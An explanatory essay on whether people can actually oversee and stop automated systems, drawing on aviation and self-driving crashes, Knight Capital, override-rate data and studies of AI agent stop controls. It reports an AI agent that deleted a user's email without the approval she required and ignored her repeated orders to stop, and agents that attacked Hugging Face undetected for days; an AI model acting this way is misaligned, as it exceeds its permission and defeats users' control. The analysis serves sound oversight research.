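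### Could the crew have saved the aircraft?

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable". All ten contributing factors they listed concern the aircraft's design or what Boeing did or failed to do. According to SKYbrary, they found that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise and deal with an unwanted MCAS activation, but didn't evaluate the alarms that might go off at the same time. Boeing's computer-based training for the new model didn't cover MCAS.

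The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation because Boeing is an American manufacturer, disagreed with Ethiopia's findings. After Ethiopia left the board's objections out of the final report, the NTSB published them on its own website (NTSB, 2022) and later added more (NTSB, 2023). The board accepted that the accident began with MCAS, but held that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. It wanted the report to list the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust as another cause, and the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor.

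France's accident investigation agency, BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS and objected mainly to the analysis of the crew's performance. It paid particular attention to the first part of the flight, before MCAS activated. The false readings had set off a stall warning, and BEA criticised the crew for not following the procedures for stall warnings and unreliable airspeed. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, which the stall procedure didn't allow.

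The dissenting agencies' best argument concerns the electric trim. The captain's nine-second input moved the stabiliser from 0.4 to 2.3 units, or about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, another 12 seconds would have removed an error of 2.5 units. If the crew had trimmed for those 12 seconds and then used the cut-out switches, the aircraft would have roughly held its own attitude, and MCAS could no longer have moved the stabiliser.

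Four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, another 737 MAX, operated by Lion Air, had crashed in Indonesia after a similar sensor fault. Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin, which Ethiopian Airlines added to its manual for pilots. In it, Boeing explained that pilots could use electric trim to stop and reverse the stabiliser's movement, but that the movement might start again five seconds after they released the trim switches. Boeing also warned that the stabiliser could reach its limit unless pilots fully counteracted the system's inputs and used both cut-out switches. A careful reader could work out that pilots should correct the trim electrically before using the cut-out switches, but the passage did not warn that the manual trim wheel might be too heavy to turn if they got the order wrong.

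The pilots could also have reduced thrust. The engines stayed near their take-off setting for most of the flight, and the speed passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. Both pilots called out "speed" but did not reduce thrust. FlightGlobal reports the French argument that this failure made manual control extremely difficult. The rig tests support that argument, since the wheel needed more force at 340 knots than at 250 even with the aircraft in trim. In the pilots' defence, the false sensor data had also stopped the automatic throttle from reducing thrust as it normally would, and they received no explicit alert about this.

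On the technical question, the dissenting agencies seem to be right that the crew had causal power when MCAS first activated. They lost most of it within about forty seconds. By the time the first officer tried the trim wheel, it had no effect, but before that the crew mostly lacked knowledge. They didn't know how much they needed to trim before cutting off the motor, and they had to work it out while a stall warning shook the captain's column and two sets of instruments disagreed. The first officer had only 361 hours of total flying experience.

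That doesn't make the crew the main cause. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) points out that the American and French critiques don't dispute Boeing's role. If a crew can recover an aircraft only by doing the right things in the right order within forty seconds, they have some causal power, but arguably not enough for a system that can kill everyone on board.

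### Uber's test car in Tempe

Almost a year earlier, an operator with a perfectly good brake failed to prevent a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A single operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

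| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The system changes its classification several times |
| 1.2 s | The system identifies an imminent collision and starts a one-second delay |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
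| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the system first detected Herzberg, and hit her at 39 mph. The operator braked after the impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and had spent about a third of the three minutes before the crash looking away from the road.

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she was about to walk in front of the car. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking violently for false alarms. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system didn't alert the operator until the second was over.

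At 44 mph, a car covers 19.7 metres per second and needs about 28 metres to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. The car covered its last 28 metres in 1.4 seconds, so to stop in time, the operator had to be braking hard at least 1.4 seconds before impact and to have noticed Herzberg well before that. It was already too late to stop when she looked up, and the car was 4 metres away when the alarm sounded.

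On the same assumptions, immediate full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The Volvo also came with emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement for the investigators, and the original braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had causal power until the last couple of seconds, but she lacked epistemic access because she didn't know that she needed to brake. An earlier alarm might have changed the outcome, but a better brake would not have.

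The operator's self-control also failed, and Uber had made that more likely. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

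### The moral crumple zone

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber with a crime.

This resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases in which the human operator of an automated system takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the metal that crumples in a car crash protects the driver. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

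Both dissenting agencies accepted the findings about MCAS and wanted the report on flight 302 to discuss the crew as well, which is reasonable if other crews are going to need the lesson. An account that covered only the pilots' mistakes would clearly fit the idea, because the pilots had no say in how many sensors MCAS used or what their training covered. Accident investigators aren't supposed to apportion blame, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau quotes the international rule on this at the front of its report.

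The Tempe crash fits Elish's account less well, because Elish's operators have little control and this one could have stopped the car by braking. It would be odd to excuse her for lack of power. But she had no power over the delay, the late alarm, the disabled Volvo brakes or the empty seat beside her, and she can be responsible for looking at her phone without being responsible for those. The people who did have power over them faced no criminal charges.

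The idea becomes less useful if people apply it to every operator who gets blamed, because some operators have a working control and good reason to know they should use it. It helps to list what the operator could have changed, and when, before deciding how much of the blame belongs to someone else.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in one morning because its staff couldn't quickly stop their own software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

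In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock markets, but missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new code reused a signal that had once switched that function on. When trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server therefore began sending orders over and over, without registering that it had already filled them.

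Over about 45 minutes, Knight received 212 small customer orders and made some 4 million trades trying to fill them, or nearly 1,500 per second. The eventual loss works out to about $10 million for each minute the software kept running.

Knight had staff at their desks with access to the servers, and they realised that something was wrong, but they had no ready way to stop the system. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident, so the technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because those servers also contained the old function, and incoming orders now triggered it there too.

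By the counterfactual test, that intervention had a large effect, but it made the outcome worse. The staff could control the servers but did not know enough to use that control well. A stop that cut the whole system off from the market would have worked without a diagnosis. It would presumably have left customers' orders unfilled for a while, but that would have cost much less than $10 million a minute.

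Knight's staff had a chance to act before trading opened. From about 8:01 that morning, the firm's systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with the old function. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Reading them then would have left almost an hour and a half to fix the eighth server. Staff therefore failed to act before 9:30 because they didn't know about the problem, and after that mostly because they had no ready way to stop the system.

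Since 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

### A runaway inbox and a power cut

An ordinary user can now be in a similar position to Knight's staff. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email.

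Yue had asked the agent to suggest which messages to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to keep within its working memory. Yue thinks her instruction to wait got lost in the process. She noticed the deletions on her phone and told the agent several times to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

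Yue's messages from her phone had no effect as a control, because they reached the agent only as more text to process. She had causal power only at the computer, where she could end the program without the agent's cooperation, so how many emails she lost depended partly on how fast she could run there. This account is her own, and there is no accident report to check it against.

Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, gave answers that worked but couldn't give enough of them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a post on the company's blog, explains why.

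The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at around the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

Delays can build up quickly. Suppose 40 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, they can keep up. At 100, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits seven and a half minutes, although every member of staff is working as fast as before and every answer still has its full effect.

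The remote workers had too little time because so many cars needed confirmation, although a single confirmation is quick. A worker who can help any one car may have very little power over a fleet that needs help all at once. The cars' behavior while they waited also mattered. Standing still is usually safe for the passengers, but a row of stationary cars at a junction can block a fire engine.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Afterwards, it said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This is a sensible repair, but it works by making the cars less dependent on people. Hiring enough staff to handle the worst hour of the year would keep people more involved, but most of them would sit idle the rest of the time.

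Staff cannot stop a system, however many of them there are, if nobody realises it is causing the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover that its agents were the likely source until 20 July.

### What an accident report can establish

A good investigation can establish in detail what happened in a particular case. The recorders on flight 302 logged the force on the control column and the movement of the stabiliser. Uber's data show what its system detected several seconds before the operator looked up. Investigators can use such evidence to determine whether a control worked that day, and often which link in the causal chain failed first.

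Accident investigations have weaker evidence for what would have happened otherwise. Investigators could not repeat the accident flight with 12 more seconds of trimming, and the rig that tested the wheel couldn't reproduce the conditions the first officer faced. Companies' accounts of their own systems need even more caution. Waymo published the number of dark junctions its cars had crossed, but a count of delayed requests would have been more useful for judging its remote staff.

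Accident reports also can't show how often a control works, because successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation. If a hundred crews faced the same fault and ninety-nine landed safely, the only full report would probably be about the crew that crashed. Someone who read only that report could easily conclude that the control was useless.

A real case shows how such a success can stay hidden. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew had the same trouble with MCAS on the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand with the wheel and landed in Jakarta. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes this earlier flight in its final report on the crash (2019), but it examined the flight so closely only because the aircraft crashed the next morning.

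## Records of use: how often operators override and what the numbers mean

Many organisations log what a system recommended and what the operator did in response. Unlike accident reports, these logs also cover days when nothing went wrong. The easiest figure to calculate from them is the override rate, the share of outputs that operators change or reject. If an admissions officer replaces 20 of 1,000 scores, her override rate is 2%.

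It is tempting to read a low rate as a sign that the tool works well, or that the officer isn't doing her job. It could be either, and there are at least two other possibilities:

- The tool is accurate, so she rarely finds anything to correct.
- The tool makes plenty of mistakes, but she defers to it and lets them through (automation bias).
- She notices the mistakes but leaves them alone, because overriding the tool gets her into trouble.
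- Her corrections never reach the committee, and she has stopped bothering to enter them.

Each possibility calls for a different response. The university should leave an accurate tool alone, help a deferential officer judge files independently, stop punishing a frightened one, and repair software that discards corrections.

A pseudo-option can also produce a high override rate. An officer who hasn't noticed that her corrections disappear may enter hundreds of them, and she would look like a very active overseer in the log.

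### Telling the explanations apart

Other data can separate these cases. The table shows what we would typically expect to find.

| Explanation for a low rate | Errors among accepted outputs | Time per case | What happens to overrides | Consequences for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | Few | Enough to check | They stand | None |
| Deferential operator | Many | Often short | They stand | None |
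| Penalised override | Many | Varies | They may stand | Warnings, missed targets, extra work |
| Pseudo-option | Many, if the tool is poor | Varies | They disappear or someone reverses them | Often none |

The error rate is the most useful of these figures and the hardest to get, because somebody has to check the outputs that the operator accepted. Suppose the university asks a second person to assess 200 of the 980 accepted files at random, without seeing the tool's scores. If 20 of those scores turn out to be wrong, there are probably about 98 wrong scores among all the accepted files. Assuming that the officer's own 20 corrections were right, she caught 20 errors out of 118, or 17%. If the second reader finds only one wrong score, the officer caught about 20 out of 25, or 80%. Her override rate is 2% either way. (A single error in a sample of 200 is thin evidence, so a careful university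 would check more files before congratulating anybody.)

A very short time per case shows that no careful review took place, but a longer time doesn't prove that one did. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that over two months doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, and that they help to pay doctors faster. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors may have had full authority to reject the software's suggestions but no time to find out when they should.

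### Two offices with the same override rate

A made-up comparison shows why it matters what happens after an override. Two benefits offices each receive 10,000 recommendations a year from the same software, and the clerks in both override 2% of them. The overrides stand in office A, but in office B a manager later reverses 95% of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
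| Overrides by clerks | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Overrides that the manager reverses | 0 | 190 |
| Recommendations that finally change | 200 (2%) | 10 (0.1%) |

The share of outputs that finally change is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that stand. In office B, this is 2% × 5% = 0.1%. If 500 of the recommendations are wrong and every override concerns one of these, the clerks in office A correct 40% of the errors and those in office B correct 2%, although both offices have an override rate of 2%. An office whose clerks override only 0.5% of cases, with every override standing, would change five times as many outcomes as office B.

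The manager in office B may not be doing any harm. People's changes can make a good forecast worse, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, so somebody needs to check whether the 190 reversed overrides were right. But the clerks have very little power over the outcome, whether their judgement is good or bad.

### Poland's profiles and Catalonia's prisons

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a computer tool that Poland's public employment services introduced in 2014 to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the tool assigned one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help the person could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2% of unemployed people got profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III.

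The rules made it difficult to change someone's category, as Niklas explains in an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG. A low override rate would therefore reflect the rules and give little evidence of whether the profiles were right. Unemployed people also had no right of appeal, so there was no record of how often an independent person would have disagreed with the tool. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, called for a right of appeal in a report that drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

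A Polish clerk may have had more influence before the system assigned a profile than after. An interview question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. A clerk who thought someone was heading for the wrong profile could in principle have chosen a different answer, and the log would have shown no override. Override counts can therefore underestimate an operator's power as well as overestimate it.

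Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Around 750 people work with it every day, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Justice professionals make the final decision and don't have to agree with the tool, but their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, suspects that staff mostly accept the tool's result.

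A more favourable explanation is that operators and RisCanvi both assess prisoners well, so they often agree without the operators deferring to the system. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than they are.

But equal accuracy doesn't fully explain near-total agreement. Suppose the tool and the staff each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in only 68%. If they agree much more often than that, either they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same file, or one is influencing the other. The prisons could find out which by having staff record their own judgement before they see the tool's result.

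Eticas cites a study of 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated at high or medium risk of violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. This doesn't by itself show that staff should override the tool much more often, because a medium rating isn't a prediction that someone will reoffend. If the tool estimated a 50% risk for a group and half of them reoffended, the estimate was accurate, but staff had no way of knowing which half to trust. The study also can't show what the prisoners who stayed inside would have done.

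The tool has also changed since then. Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop RisCanvi, made this point in response to an Eticas audit that used data from 2015. He said that the algorithm began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016, which he believes reduced false alarms (Euronews, 2024). The audit firm Dribia studied justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality. But it also found that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend.

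An override rate for violent young inmates alone would be much more informative than the overall rate. If staff override the tool no more often for these inmates than for anyone else, they probably aren't compensating for its known weakness.

The rate also leaves out prisoners without a valid assessment. Between 2017 and 2022, 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons, and 5,785 of them had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Either nobody had assessed them or their last assessment was more than six months old. Staff had no valid assessment to agree or disagree with, so agreement figures can't show how well they handled most of these prisoners.

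### What call workers did with wrong scores

In most workplaces nobody knows which of an automated system's outputs were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to find out. Call workers at the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide whether to "screen in" a report, meaning that a social worker will investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has helped them decide by using the family's administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20.

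If the tool gives a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child will be removed from home, it flags the report as a "mandatory" screen-in. A call worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

For a while the tool calculated some scores from faulty data, often because a database query wrongly returned zero. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Their data on the tool in use run to December 2017 and cover 11,802 reports. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no real choice about those.

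| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score would have triggered the flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Correct score would have triggered the flag, after its introduction | 71% |
| Worker saw the flag | 66% |
| Worker saw the flag, but only because of the fault | 57% |

Workers overrode 34% of all the flags they saw and 43% of the mistaken ones. Someone who overrode flags at random would have the same rate for both, so the difference is good evidence that the workers could partly tell correct flags from mistaken ones. This makes the difference much more useful than either rate alone.

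The workers also caught mistakes in the other direction. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range. The reports that workers closed can't be checked this way, because nobody visited those families.

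The workers did worse with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in these reports about as often as others with the same displayed score. Even at the top, most of the mistaken flags led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a caller can describe something alarming about a family whose correct score is low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could still look up the original records, which often held the correct information, and because they had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. A worker who joined later might not have the same skill. The study examined past decisions, so the researchers couldn't vary these conditions to see which mattered.

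They also warn against treating adherence as a measure of trust. A worker may believe the score and still close the case, for instance because someone has just investigated the family. The county screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as it has the capacity for, so overriding a flag may free a social worker for another child.

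The data show which reports the county finally investigated, so if a worker wanted to close a flagged case and the supervisor refused, the case presumably counts as one in which the worker followed the tool. Workers may therefore have tried to override more than 34% of the flags.

### When overriding counts against the operator

Former employees of naviHealth describe something harsher than having to ask a supervisor, which takes some effort but isn't a punishment. NaviHealth, an American company owned by UnitedHealth Group since 2020, manages care for health insurers. It oversees the rehabilitation of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

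Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents with targets for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, the case managers were to keep patients' stays within 3% of the total days the algorithm predicted. For 2023, the target was less than 1%.

The targets leave little room for longer stays, as a rough calculation shows. One case manager whom the reporters observed had 27 patients, and the algorithm allotted one of them 17 days. If it had allotted 17 days to each, the total would be 459 days. The 2022 target would then allow nearly 14 extra days in total, just short of another week for two patients. The 2023 target would allow fewer than five, so one patient staying another week would exceed it unless other patients left early. Under the 2023 document, even patients who left because they had to return to hospital counted towards the average.

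The former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. Others said that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining.

Staff also complained that their recommendations had no effect. Physician reviewers made the final decision when a case might end in a denial. In 2021 employees in at least two states protested that reviewers were cutting off patients the employees had said should stay, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers whom Ross and Herman interviewed for their last report said most of their requests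 for longer stays failed. The former employees were few, and most spoke anonymously, so their accounts can't establish how often this happened across the company.

UnitedHealth told STAT it is false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. NaviHealth said that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, says that the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but only its doctors, about 122 of them, can deny it, and that the doctors do so without relying on nH Predict. According to the filing, the tool helps coordinators choose when to review whether a patient should stay, but the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule.

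According to the company, a coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can simply approve it, which gives the coordinator a lot of causal power. In that case, a strict target would penalize coordinators for using a power they have. If reviewers routinely overruled coordinators, as the former employees suggest, then coordinators faced the target and also lacked that power, and abolishing the target wouldn't have given it to them.

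Even if no doctor ever looks at the prediction, a review schedule based on it influences when someone asks whether a patient should leave. A review on day 16 gives the company an earlier chance to end payment than a review on day 30.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they allege that patients who appeal these denials win more than 90% of the time. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit".

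If both figures were right and applied to denials, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so 0.18% of the denials would be reversed. Neither the 90% nor the 0.18% would measure how many denials are wrong, because few denials would be appealed and people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. Winning can also take too long to help. Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer stopped paying on day 17 after the algorithm had predicted 16.6 days. A judge decided in her favour more than a year later, by which time she had spent her life savings.

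In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He let the contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over some of the data that would distinguish between the explanations for a low override rate. These data include documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, and records of how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. The court cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That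 fits the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the algorithm, and any of these could have contributed to the increase.

As of mid-August 2026, the court had not ruled on the central allegation, that nH Predict decides coverage, and it remained unproven. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. The motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the two sides were still arguing about documents and a defence UnitedHealth wanted to add.

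### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People who use AI agents usually don't have to justify stopping one to anyone else, so penalties explain less of their behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

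| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops. In the first row, new users have had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the second row, new users have had about 10 sessions.

As people gain experience with the agent, they approve individual steps less often but interrupt it more often, so looking at only one of these measures would lead to the opposite conclusion about supervision from looking at only the other. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step (acting as gates, in Baum and Laux's terms) and instead watch what the agent does and step in when something goes wrong (acting as switches).

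This is plausible, but Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. And because manual approval is the default, part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste.

An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had the help they needed. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so a user who steps away briefly may well miss the chance to interrupt.

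Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A fall in interventions is more reassuring when results also improve. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

Claude also classified much of the other data, and Anthropic says that privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand. The study covers one provider over a few months, and most of the use is software development, where people can test the results before releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges these limitations, but it also sells the agent and uses the findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. The numbers may still be right, but independent researchers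 would need access to the data to check them.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) summarises a later test in which Anthropic slipped a clearly dangerous command in among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Most approved the command even though they could have refused, and an ordinary log would have recorded their approvals like any others.

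## Surveys, fieldwork and inquiries: the controls operators are given and what becomes of their reports

The testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command had a way to refuse it, but whether people can stop an AI agent depends on what its provider built, which is hard to find out without trying the product. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public information on 30 agents and recorded, among other things, how a user can interrupt each one.

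### Stop buttons on 30 AI agents

The team began with 95 candidates, found with the help of AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, cope with vaguely described tasks and be able to change things outside the conversation, for instance by editing files. It also had to be prominent, for example because many people searched for it or because its developer was worth at least a billion dollars, and the public had to be able to use it without programming skills. The selection reflects the market on 31 December 2025, so some products will have changed since.

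Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including one on emergency stops. Each researcher handled certain kinds of fields for all 30 agents, which makes the answers easier to compare, and a colleague reviewed every answer. The researchers read documentation and tried demos where they could, but they didn't run experiments to see whether the controls worked.

Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n have none, even though they act on their own. The paper gives no breakdown for the other six. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If a shop has one agent that answers complaints and another that issues refunds, and the refund agent starts paying everybody twice, the manager may have to stop both. As with Herrmann's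 emergency stops, people may put off using this option.

Correcting an agent while it works takes a different kind of control. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale from 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to 5, where the user only watches.

| Product type | Number of agents | Typical level | What people can do during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | Reply after each set of actions |
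| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | Very little, with two of the five |
| Business platform, during set-up | 13 | 1 to 2 | Choose triggers, limits and approvals |
| Business platform, once running | The same 13 | 3 to 5 | Nothing by default, on six of them |

Users of the two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily steer them between sending a request and getting the result. Neither is among the four agents with no documented way to stop them, so a user may be able to end a task that is going wrong but not correct it.

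On the business platforms, the employee who sets up an agent has most of the power, because they decide what triggers it and which steps need approval. After that, a new email can start the agent with nobody watching. HubSpot Breeze, for example, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A colleague who later notices something odd therefore depends on the choices made at setup.

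By the scale's definition, a user at level 5 has no means of getting involved during the task, but the level doesn't cover limits set beforehand. Someone who can limit a level 5 agent to a budget of £50 before it starts has more power over the risk than someone who can comment on every step of a chat agent that has already spent the money.

### Missing entries and missing buttons

A control may exist even though nobody has documented it. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. The four agents lack a *documented* stop, but one of them may well have a stop button that isn't in the manual. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and only four offered substantive comments, so a company's silence doesn't confirm that its agent has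 no stop.

In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, a thread on the user forum of the software company ServiceNow, a customer asked how to stop a running agent. Someone who appears to work for the company pointed to a button labelled "End flow" and added that customers had been asking for one. The customer upgraded to the version in that person's screenshot, and then to a newer one, but still couldn't find the button. The alternative was to end the agent's conversation with a line of code. This customer was only testing, but an employee watching an agent send wrong invoices would have had the same trouble.

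A buyer can settle both kinds of doubt by starting a harmless task, stopping it and checking what keeps running. This test takes a few minutes and gives better evidence than any manual, particularly since stopping an agent may still let its queued payments go through.

### Knowing when to press pause

Even a perfect stop button is useful only if somebody notices when to press it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents neglect this half of the problem. Their work draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code can do ordinary lab tasks in a way a scientist would accept.

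For Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what the controls are for.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret the steps the agent takes as well as the result.
- Control: the user can direct the agent, for example by limiting which files it may open.
- Intervention: the user can step in soon enough to pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or to roll back what it did.

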